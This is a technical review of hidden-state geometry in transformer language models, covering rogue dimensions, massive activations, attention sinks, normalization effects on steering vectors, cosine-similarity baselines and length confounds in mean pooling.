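Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In two older models that give each word a single fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than about 11% of the average cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest coordinates from each transformer, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer. Two uses of the same word also became consistently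 more alike than two random words, even in the upper layers, so part of Ethayarajh's conclusion about context was due to a handful of coordinates.

A large but constant coordinate pushes every cosine towards 1 without changing which pairs are more similar than others. A coordinate that averages zero but varies a lot can strongly affect which pairs are more similar while adding little to the average cosine. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed all the cosines without the largest coordinates and correlated them with the originals (last column of the table). In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate contributes 76% of the average cosine, but the cosines computed without it still explain 82% of the variation in the originals, so it mostly adds a constant offset. In BERT's eleventh layer, the cosines computed without one coordinate explain only 5% of the variation, so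 which tokens look similar depends almost entirely on that coordinate.

They repeated the test with Euclidean distance, which is directly relevant to subtraction because it is the length of the difference between two vectors. In GPT-2's ninth layer, distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explained 0.2% of the variation in the full distances. First tokens probably account for much of these three coordinates' effect. Each input had 128 tokens, so only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, but those pairs could have by far the largest distances.

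### Whether the model needs these coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also dominate the model's output. They set one coordinate $i$ of one layer to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

$$I(i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid h_i=0)\big].$$

Here $P(s)$ is the model's probability distribution over tokens for input $s$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. They averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions for each coordinate in the last four layers. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's dominance and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

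Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found what looks like the opposite. They disabled two outlier coordinates in all twelve layers of a BERT model already fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random coordinates had no effect. However, the two experiments differ in important ways, since they disabled the coordinates in every layer and studied BERT and RoBERTa rather than GPT-2 or XLNet. They also note that a model recovers fully if it is fine-tuned after the coordinates are disabled.

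Both experiments set a coordinate to zero, which removes its usual value as well as its variation. A model may depend heavily on a constant of 180 even if that constant contains no information about the text. To test whether the variation matters, a researcher would have to set the coordinate to its average rather than to zero.

### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues investigated whether the outliers arise from how often tokens occur in training data. They ran BERT on Wikipedia text and correlated the size of each outlier coordinate with the frequency of the token at that position. One outlier correlated with frequency much more strongly than random coordinates did in the middle layers, and the other did so in the early layers. With both outliers disabled, BERT predicted common words too often and rare words not often enough. Transformers trained on proteins and on audio, whose vocabularies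 have only 30 to 40 tokens, had no such outliers. These results fit the frequency explanation, but the evidence is correlational, and frequent tokens also include the punctuation marks that receive unusually high attention. *BERT Busters* (2021) traces the same outliers to large scaling factors in layer normalization.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Research on larger models has focused on how extreme activations relate to token position and punctuation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues found single values up to 100,000 times larger than others in the same model. They count a value as massive if it is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, massive values occur in two fixed coordinates out of 4,096, at the starting token and at the first period or newline. These values barely change between texts, so they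 work like a constant that the model adds at certain tokens. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), some values in Gemma 3 exceed 65,536, which is too large for a common 16-bit number format.

The tokens with massive activations tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The attention weights of each head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) must sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, much of the weight goes to the first token.

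Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the two are connected. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This map turns nearly any token towards one particular direction $s$. In one or two early layers, the feed-forward block's output in each affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

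$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state and $\lambda_k$ is very large. All the affected coordinates share the same $s$, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they go through much the same process. Later attention blocks then receive almost the same vector from every such token, which makes these tokens easy for a head to single out as a default target.

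Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary items they placed at the first position developed massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, these activations appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the thirty-first, so they are present in almost any layer from which a researcher might take a concept vector.

Other 2026 papers broadly agree on the mechanism. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the spike arises in a single layer, and that the first token's hidden state then keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. Sinks appear one layer after the spike. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coordinate of the feed-forward block's input determines whether a token develops a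 massive activation. This would match the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues if $s$ lies mostly along that coordinate.

The size of a spike is a poor guide to its importance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained different versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. The standard version had a maximum activation of 3,818. Adding another normalization step at the end of each block reduced this to 520, left nearly as many sinks and slightly improved text prediction. Turning off weight decay, a training rule that shrinks a model's parameters, raised the maximum to 12,275 and made prediction slightly worse. A model can evidently learn to work without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues call them indispensable, which may be true of models that have already learned to rely on them.

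The choice of coordinate also appears to be arbitrary. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The sink's position also varied between seeds and was not always the first token, so dropping the first token before averaging may not remove the spike.

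### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

An older explanation of anisotropy is that rare tokens cause it. Training pushes the vectors of tokens that did not occur away from the model's current prediction, which might gradually move them all in one direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on character- and byte-level models, which have few or no rare tokens. These models were also anisotropic, often more so than ordinary ones. Every layer of every speech model they tested had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Most image transformers were anisotropic in some layers, while most convolutional image networks, which do not use attention, were not.

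Godey and colleagues also fed random embeddings to an untrained transformer block and added the same vector to every input. The outputs were always slightly more similar to one another than the inputs. Adding a longer vector made attention sharper, with more weight on a few tokens. In saved training checkpoints of BERT, the vectors that determine attention weights drifted along shared directions as attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that anisotropy comes with it, though they could follow this process in only one kind of model.

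Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, report that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. If so, the transformer architecture does not make anisotropy inevitable. Godey and colleagues also found that one image transformer, MiT, was isotropic and another, ViT, was nearly so. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that transformers tend to be anisotropic than that they must be. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) adds that some conclusions in this literature depend on unreliable measures of isotropy.

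A low average cosine also does not rule out massive activations. McClendon and colleagues found them in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. If only the first of 512 tokens has one, two randomly chosen tokens will both have it about once in 262,000 pairs, so the average hardly changes.

### What survives subtraction

Suppose an angry text has the pooled vector (10, 1) and a calm text has (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, but their difference is (0, 2), because subtraction cancels the offset they share. Pooling makes high cosines more common, because averaging shrinks the parts specific to each token and leaves $\mu$ unchanged. If $r$ is 0.8 and two tokens of the same text have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example on sampling noise, the expected cosine rises from 0.61 for two random tokens to about 0.94 for two unrelated 400-token texts. A cosine of 0.94 between the angry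 and calm averages would therefore not mean that the model barely distinguishes them.

Two models with the same average cosine can behave quite differently under subtraction. Holmström and colleagues report 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. They also counted how many principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by variance) are needed to cover 98% of the variance around the mean. The count for OPT is 3,477, so its high cosine comes mostly from a shared offset that subtraction removes. Qwen3 needs only two components, which means that when one random hidden state is subtracted from another, 98% of the expected squared length of the difference lies in a single plane.

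A massive activation behaves like an offset if every text contains the same number of them per token. Length breaks this condition, as in the earlier first-token example, but so does punctuation. Suppose the first token and the first period each add 1,000 to coordinate 1, all texts have 20 tokens, and the concept adds 2 to coordinate 2. If 90% of the angry texts and 60% of the calm ones contain a period, the difference in means is

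$$\left(\frac{(0.9-0.6)\times 1000}{20},\;2\right)=(15,2),$$

which has a cosine of only 0.13 with the concept axis, although the lengths match perfectly. Dropping the first token would not help here.

Last-token pooling can have the same problem. If each text is one sentence, its final token may also be its first period, which could have a massive activation in a model like LLaMA2-7B. This is harmless if it happens in every text. But if a sentence contains an earlier abbreviation such as "Dr.", the massive activation may occur there instead, and the pooled vector then changes drastically for reasons unrelated to the concept.

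It is harder to say whether token frequency is a confound, as with the exclamation marks in angry letters. If a coordinate follows token frequency, as Puccetti and colleagues found in BERT and RoBERTa, the difference between the pooled activations of formal and casual text will include that coordinate, because formal text uses rarer words.

The coordinate-by-coordinate formula can also be used to check a finished vector. Coordinate $i$ contributes a share $v_i^2/\|v\|^2$ of the squared length of a difference $v$. For (15, 2), the first coordinate contributes 98%. If one or two coordinates out of several thousand hold most of a vector's squared length, and the same coordinates are extreme in unrelated text, the vector probably reflects punctuation, position or length more than the concept. Counts by Adler and colleagues suggest how many coordinates to examine. They found that the typical size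 in some layer was more than 15 times the median for 10 of 768 coordinates in GPT-2, 14 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen3-14B.

### Geometry and meaning

These measurements show where hidden states lie, but they use no labels for meaning, so they cannot show what any direction represents. Anisotropy also does not necessarily mean that representations are poor. In Holmström and colleagues' comparison, the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models were the most anisotropic and also the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that isotropy conflicts with well-separated clusters. A model that groups texts tightly by topic cannot also spread them evenly in all directions, so perfect isotropy could mean that useful structure is missing.

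The variance along a direction is also a poor guide to its meaning. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a hidden state came from. In the layers of BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 where two components held nearly all the variance, probes restricted to those components did no better than chance, while probes that used only the remaining 2% of the variance were right 96% to 99% of the time.

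## Layer normalization and cosine similarity

The measurements so far describe hidden states in the residual stream, before normalization. Most current models normalize these states before each attention or feed-forward block. Two different hidden states can therefore give the next block the same input, and a steering vector of fixed length can have a large effect on one token and almost none on another.

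### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

There are two common ways to normalize a hidden state $h$ with $d$ coordinates. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the older one, LayerNorm, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) compares it with RMSNorm:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h)=g\odot\frac{h-\bar h\mathbf 1}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)^2+\varepsilon}}+b,\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h)=g\odot\frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i h_i^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

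Here $\bar h$ is the average of this hidden state's coordinates (not an average over tokens), $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of all ones, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The model learns the weights $g$ and the offset $b$, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, while the Llama models use RMSNorm.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) describes LayerNorm geometrically. The coordinates of $h-\bar h\mathbf 1$ sum to zero, so subtracting $\bar h$ from each coordinate removes exactly the component of $h$ along $\mathbf 1$. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales the result to length $\sqrt d$. LayerNorm has the same output for (1, 2, 6) and (11, 12, 16), since both become (−2, −1, 3) after the subtraction. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and gives them different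 outputs. In a LayerNorm model, a difference in means that pointed along $\mathbf 1$ could separate two sets of texts perfectly even though no block could use it.

The component along $\mathbf 1$ is usually small. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) measured the angle between each hidden state and $\mathbf 1$ for a million tokens of Wikipedia in seven models. In six models the average was within 1.3 degrees of a right angle. In GPT-2 XL it was 101.5 degrees, which puts about 4% of the squared length along $\mathbf 1$. A researcher can check a difference vector by subtracting the average of its coordinates from each one and measuring how much length is lost. This subtraction does not remove a rogue dimension. If one coordinate out of 4,096 is 1,000 and the rest are zero, the average is only 0.24,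 so the large coordinate barely changes.

The learned weights $g$ matter more. *BERT Busters* lists them for BERT's two outlier coordinates. In layer 11 the average weight is 0.817, but coordinate 308 has 1.671 and coordinate 381 has 0.185, so a difference in coordinate 308 becomes nine times as large as an equal difference in coordinate 381. The weights also vary by layer, and in layer 1 coordinate 308 has only 0.343.

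BERT normalizes at the end of each layer, so its recorded hidden states already include the learned weights $g$. GPT-2 and Llama normalize at the start of each block, and researchers usually record the state before that. A rogue dimension can then dominate a cosine even though the next block's weight almost removes it, and a large weight can make a modest coordinate matter more. Multiplying a difference vector by $g$ better approximates what the next block receives. Without $g$, RMSNorm would not change a state's direction, so the weights must cause the rotation that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B, which averages 20 degrees before attention and 25 degrees before the feed-forward block.

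### Adding a small vector before RMSNorm

Steering adds a vector $\delta$ to the hidden state before the next block normalizes it. Leaving out $g$ and $\varepsilon$, RMSNorm is $N(h)=\sqrt d\,h/\|h\|$. Let $\hat h=h/\|h\|$ be the direction of the hidden state, and split $\delta$ into a part along $\hat h$ and a perpendicular part $\delta_\perp=\delta-(\hat h\cdot\delta)\hat h$. If $\delta$ is small, only the parallel part changes the length noticeably:

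$$\|h+\delta\|\approx\|h\|+\hat h\cdot\delta.$$

Dividing $h+\delta$ by this length and dropping terms of second order gives

$$N(h+\delta)\approx N(h)+\frac{\sqrt d}{\|h\|}\,\delta_\perp.$$

So normalization removes the part of $\delta$ parallel to $h$ and divides the rest by the length of $h$. The same formula holds for LayerNorm if we first subtract the components along $\mathbf 1$ from both $h$ and $\delta$.

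Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a hidden state of length 100 turns it by $\arctan(10/100)$, or 5.7 degrees. The same vector turns a hidden state of length 400 by only 1.4 degrees. The effect levels off for larger vectors. A perpendicular vector of length 100 turns a state of length 100 by 45 degrees, and doubling the vector increases the angle to only 63 degrees. With the doubled vector, normalization also shrinks the original content of the hidden state to 45% of its former size, which may be one reason strong steering makes text incoherent.

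The parallel part stays in the residual stream, so it can still indirectly affect how far later blocks turn the state. Suppose it lengthens a state from 100 to 110, and a later block adds a perpendicular vector of length 30. That block now turns the state by 15.3 degrees instead of 16.7.

Normalization erases the part of a difference in means that is parallel to a token's hidden state. The size of that part depends on the token, but anisotropy makes some of the loss predictable. If the token-specific part of a hidden state is mostly perpendicular to the global mean, the share of squared length that normalization erases from a shift along the global mean is about equal to the average cosine between random tokens. With an average cosine of 0.9, about 90% is erased. A difference in means can easily include a component along the global mean. For example, if the hidden states of angry texts were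 10% longer than those of calm texts and otherwise identical, their difference in means would separate the two sets, but the next block would receive the same input from both after normalization.

### Growth with depth and the choice of steering strength

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so hidden states tend to get longer with depth. Gupta and colleagues found this in the models they studied, with especially strong growth in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. If states are four times as long at a later layer, a steering vector has to be four times as long to turn them by the same angle. A vector added early also has less effect on the state's direction at later layers, unless the blocks in between respond by adding more in the same direction. In the example above, the angle falls from 5.7 degrees where the vector is added to 1.4 degrees once the state's length has grown to 400.

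The growth of hidden states with depth complicates comparisons between layers. If a researcher adds vectors of the same length at layers 10 and 25 and finds that layer 10 works better, the concept may be easier to change there, or the hidden states may just be shorter. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that common methods scale their vectors differently. Contrastive Activation Addition gives its vectors the same length across behaviours but not across layers. Activation Addition leaves them at their raw length, so the same coefficient can add vectors of quite different lengths. Raw differences probably also grow with depth, which would compensate for some of the growth in hidden states. Results would be easier to compare if researchers reported the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical hidden state's length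 at that layer.

The hidden states of tokens within a single text also differ in length. Gupta and colleagues report an average length of 12.1 across all layers of Llama-3-8B and a maximum of 549, presumably at a token with a massive activation. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 would turn a state of average length by about 40 degrees and the longest state by about 1 degree. After the normalization that precedes attention, the longest state is only 1.6 times as long as the average.

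### Averaging before or after normalization

Because token lengths differ so much, it matters whether a researcher averages hidden states first or normalizes them first. A plain mean weights each token's direction by the length of its hidden state:

$$\frac1n\sum_t h_t=\frac1n\sum_t\|h_t\|\,\hat h_t.$$

Tokens whose hidden states have larger norms have more influence on the direction of the mean, and normalizing the mean afterwards does not change its direction. If a text has two tokens with hidden states (100, 0) and (0, 10), their mean is (50, 5), which is only 5.7 degrees from the first token's direction. Scaling both to length 1 before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from each.

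Averaging first therefore gives more weight to tokens with long hidden states, especially those with massive activations. If a 100-token text in Llama-3-8B had one state of length 549 and 99 of length 12.1, the long state would make up 31% of the total length. Normalizing first reduces its weight to 1% and raises the weight of tokens with short hidden states. Neither rule gives more weight to the tokens that express the concept, unless their hidden states happen to be long or short.

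Normalizing first does have one theoretical advantage, which is that it matches what the next block reads. The block computes its queries, keys and values (the vectors that attention uses) as linear functions of the normalized states. For any linear function with coefficients $w$,

$$\frac1n\sum_t w\cdot N(h_t)=w\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_t N(h_t)\Big),$$

so the average of the normalized states gives the average value of every such function. The plain mean does not. The learned weights $g$ don't affect this argument, since $w$ can absorb them. But steering happens in the residual stream, where hidden states are not normalized. To use a difference of normalized averages for steering, a researcher has to convert it back to the right scale, for example by multiplying by the typical hidden-state length and dividing by $\sqrt d$.

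### Cosines that depend on arbitrary scaling

Researchers often compare two concept vectors by their cosine, for example to check whether "anger" is close to "hostility". This assumes that lengths and angles in the space are meaningful. The difference vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but if the first coordinate were measured in units a third as large, they would become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

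*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that training can leave these units undetermined. It studies linear recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest from the dot product. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 3 changes the cosines but not the predictions. The penalty on large values determines whether training fixes the scale. If the penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. In one extreme case, such a rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If the penalty applies to user and item vectors separately, the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

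Steck and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that which items looked similar depended heavily on the scaling. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but their proofs cover only linear models. In response, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the ambiguity vanishes if the vectors are kept at length 1 during training with a suitable objective. Normalizing the vectors after dot-product training would not be enough, because computing a cosine already does that.

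Transformers have this ambiguity in some places but not in others. Tripling one coordinate of $g$ and dividing by three the weights that multiply that coordinate in the next block would leave the model's output unchanged. Cosines between hidden states recorded after $g$ are therefore partly arbitrary. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, stretching one coordinate would change the length that RMSNorm divides by. The change would differ for each token, so fixed weights could not in general compensate. Rotating the whole stream or rescaling it uniformly can preserve the model's output, but neither changes any cosine. This answers Steck and colleagues' objection for difference vectors from the residual stream, though it does not show that the angles between these vectors track meaning.

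Yao and colleagues show that, in a model without position-dependent rotations, one can apply any invertible linear map to a head's queries and a compensating map to its keys without changing any attention score. The usual rotations restrict which maps work, but cosines between keys are still not well defined.

They also distinguish difference vectors from probe weights, although both are lists of $d$ numbers. If an invertible linear map $A$ changes the hidden states, a difference vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same scores. This preserves the score $w\cdot v$ but generally changes the cosine between $w$ and $v$. In the earlier example with unequal noise, the difference in means was (1, 1) and the best detector was (1, 0.01). Their cosine is 0.71, even though both concern the same property. A low cosine between a probe and a difference in means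 is therefore weak evidence that they represent different concepts.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on meaning instead of using the ordinary dot product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language (English or French) and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

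To find one, they look at the output vectors $\gamma_y$, one for each vocabulary item $y$, whose dot products with the final hidden state give the model's scores for the next token. They assume that, for an item drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. They also assume that there are $d$ mutually separable concepts whose directions span the space. These assumptions still leave $d$ free numbers, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. Setting all of them to 1 gives

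$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are differences between output vectors, such as queen minus king.

For differences between final hidden states, the matching formula uses the covariance itself rather than its inverse:

$$\cos_C(v,w)=\frac{v^\top\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)\,w}{\sqrt{v^\top\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)\,v}\;\sqrt{w^\top\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)\,w}}.$$

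Adding $v$ to the final hidden state changes the score of token $y$ by $v\cdot\gamma_y$, so $\cos_C$ is the correlation, over the whole vocabulary, between the score changes from $v$ and those from $w$. It does not depend on how the space is scaled, but it counts every vocabulary item equally, including thousands that would make no sense in a given context. It also does not directly describe vectors from earlier layers.

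The method also needs concepts with suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that truthfulness has no such pairs, and neither do many other concepts for which researchers use pooled differences. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to categories without natural opposites, such as "animal", and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

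Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the perpendicular directions in these papers are mostly a product of the method. Multiplying by the inverse covariance amounts to whitening, which rescales the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this makes most vectors nearly perpendicular. Using the original code, they found that words for joy had values spread around zero along the sadness direction, although opposites would be expected to have negative values. Made-up categories such as "toaster, penguin, jelly" and a random, untrained set of output vectors gave similar results.

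These tests do not refute the definition, which requires separable concepts to be perpendicular but allows other concepts to be perpendicular too. But they show that a value near zero is weak evidence that two concepts are separable. This is a problem for *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats near-zero values between language concepts as a sign of approximate separability. A value far from zero would be more informative, because whitening makes it less likely to occur by chance.

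*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also gives a theoretical reason to use the ordinary dot product. It shows, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular under this product. The training procedure might therefore determine the angles between concepts even if the training objective does not.

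### What to compare a cosine with

The spread of $1/\sqrt d$ for random directions is, as noted earlier, too narrow a baseline for hidden states. For two independent difference vectors that contain nothing but sampling noise, with covariance proportional to $\Sigma$, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

If half the variance lies along one direction and the other half is spread evenly over the rest, the typical magnitude of the cosine similarity between two random vectors is 0.5. Holmström and colleagues found that two components hold 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, which makes the typical magnitude at least 0.69. Two meaningless vectors in such a model could easily have a cosine similarity of 0.7.

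The baseline cosine may not be centred on zero either. Suppose "anger minus neutral" and "joy minus neutral" both compare emotional stories with the same neutral encyclopedia texts. If anger, joy and the style of stories each shift the hidden state by 1 in perpendicular directions, the two vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their cosine is 0.5, all of it due to style. Subtracting the average of all the emotions instead creates the opposite bias. With $k$ unrelated concepts of equal strength, any two of the resulting vectors have a cosine of $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.2 for six emotions.

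A better baseline is a set of vectors for unrelated concepts, built with the same model, layer, pooling rule and type of comparison set. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) similarly compares the overlap between two attention heads with the overlap between random subspaces, rather than with zero. For concept vectors, a baseline of random subspaces would be too easy to beat for the reasons above, so the baseline should come from real text.

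Noise also lowers the cosine between related concepts. If each estimated vector has a cosine of 0.62 with its true direction, as in the earlier example with 50 texts per set, two independent estimates of the same concept have an expected cosine of about $0.62^2=0.38$. A cosine of 0.38 between "anger" and "hostility" could then occur even if their true directions were identical. Split-half agreement shows how high a cosine one could reasonably expect with this much noise.

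A raw cosine between two concept vectors is informative when both vectors come from the same place in the residual stream, both have high split-half agreement, neither is dominated by a few coordinates, and the cosine is clearly outside the range for unrelated concepts. For example, if anger and hostility have a cosine of 0.8, while the cosines between anger and twenty unrelated concepts range from 0.2 to 0.4, the anger and hostility vectors very likely share something specific. What they share may still be a confound, such as text length if the angry and hostile texts are both unusually short.

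## Experiments on text length

The algebra above shows that a mismatch in text length can outweigh the concept in a mean-pooled difference. Most experiments on real text have instead measured how length changes the cosine between two pooled vectors. That effect is related but has a different cause, and it need not appear in a difference vector.

### A formula for the expected cosine

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each hidden state as a shared vector plus noise:

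$$h_i=\mu+\sigma\epsilon_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every token and $\epsilon_i$ is independent noise with variance 1 in each of $d$ coordinates. Averaging $n$ tokens divides the typical size of the noise by $\sqrt n$ but leaves $\mu$ unchanged, so, as noted earlier, two long texts look alike even if they have nothing in common. For unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

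$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\kappa/m}\,\sqrt{1+\kappa/n}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The noise-to-mean ratio $\kappa$ compares the squared length of one token's noise with that of $\mu$. (It is the $r^2$ of the earlier formula for random tokens, which is the case $m=n=1$.)

Mitra and Kumar tested the formula on random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, $\sigma=1$ and $\|\mu\|=10$, so $\kappa$ is about 41. The expected cosine is 0.71 between two 100-token texts and 0.62 between a 100-token text and a 50-token text. The test uses no language model, so this difference comes entirely from averaging.

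Mitra and Kumar then looked for the effect in real models. Some studies had concluded from cosines that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar took 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and computed a "Python proximity" for each, which is the cosine between Python and another language minus the average cosine between that language and the rest. In four code models, the ratio of the shortest solution's token count to the longest one's explained 52% to 75% of the variation in Python proximity. The depth of the code's syntax tree and the share of common tokens explained almost no additional variation. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

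These correlations are strong, but they do not show that averaging caused them. If a Python solution is nearly as long as the Java one, the two programs probably also have a similar structure. A translation that is twice as long as the original may be loose.

Under the formula, a shorter text always has a lower expected cosine, so Python's short token sequences would lower its similarity to other languages and hide any special role it has. Mitra and Kumar argue the opposite, that the short sequences inflate this similarity. With the synthetic values, Python's proximity would be −0.08 if its solution had 50 tokens and those in the other languages had 100, and −0.01 if its solution had 90. Proximity rises with the length ratio, as in the data, but only because Python's disadvantage shrinks.

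### When length matters most

Mitra and Kumar also say that the effect grows in proportion to anisotropy, which they identify with $\kappa$. But a large $\kappa$ means that noise outweighs the shared vector, so it indicates less anisotropy. For two texts of $n$ tokens each, the expected cosine is $n/(n+\kappa)$, and its sensitivity to a proportional change in length is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \ln n}\left(\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\right)=\frac{n\kappa}{(n+\kappa)^2}.$$

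This peaks at $\kappa=n$ and falls towards zero on either side.

| $\kappa$ | Cosine of two random tokens | Two 100-token texts | Two 200-token texts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 41 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In strongly anisotropic models, averaging already brings the cosine so close to 1 that extra length barely changes it. The formula's derivation assumes that $\kappa$ is far below 1, but the synthetic test uses $\kappa = 41$, at which random tokens would be nearly perpendicular. The test therefore exaggerates how much a real model's cosines would change. Even a tiny change in the cosine can produce a high $R^2$ (share of variation explained) if the cosines vary little for other reasons.

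Mitra and Kumar make the same mistake in explaining their results for CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one space. Length explained 21% of the variation with CLIP's usual last-token pooling but less than 1% with mean pooling. They attribute this to low anisotropy and hence a small $\kappa$, but low anisotropy means a large $\kappa$. The formula also hardly applies here, because they compared captions with one fixed image rather than with other captions.

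### Centered kernel alignment

To argue that length and not content drives the cosines, Mitra and Kumar repeated the analysis with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Linear CKA takes two matrices with matching rows, here the hidden states of tokens that occur in both texts:

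$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, it lists the dot products between all pairs of tokens within each text and checks whether the two lists match. With CKA, the variation in Python proximity that the predictors explained fell from 72% to 13% in CodeLlama-7B, and the coefficient for length changed from +0.86 to −0.37. For the translations, length explained less than 1%.

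Mitra and Kumar say that CKA is immune to the length effect because it involves no pooling. They also say that invertible linear maps do not change CKA, but Kornblith and colleagues show that only rotation and uniform scaling leave it unchanged. This restriction is deliberate. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any index unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many coordinates as examples. Such an index would make a comparison of a few dozen tokens with 4,096 coordinates each meaningless.

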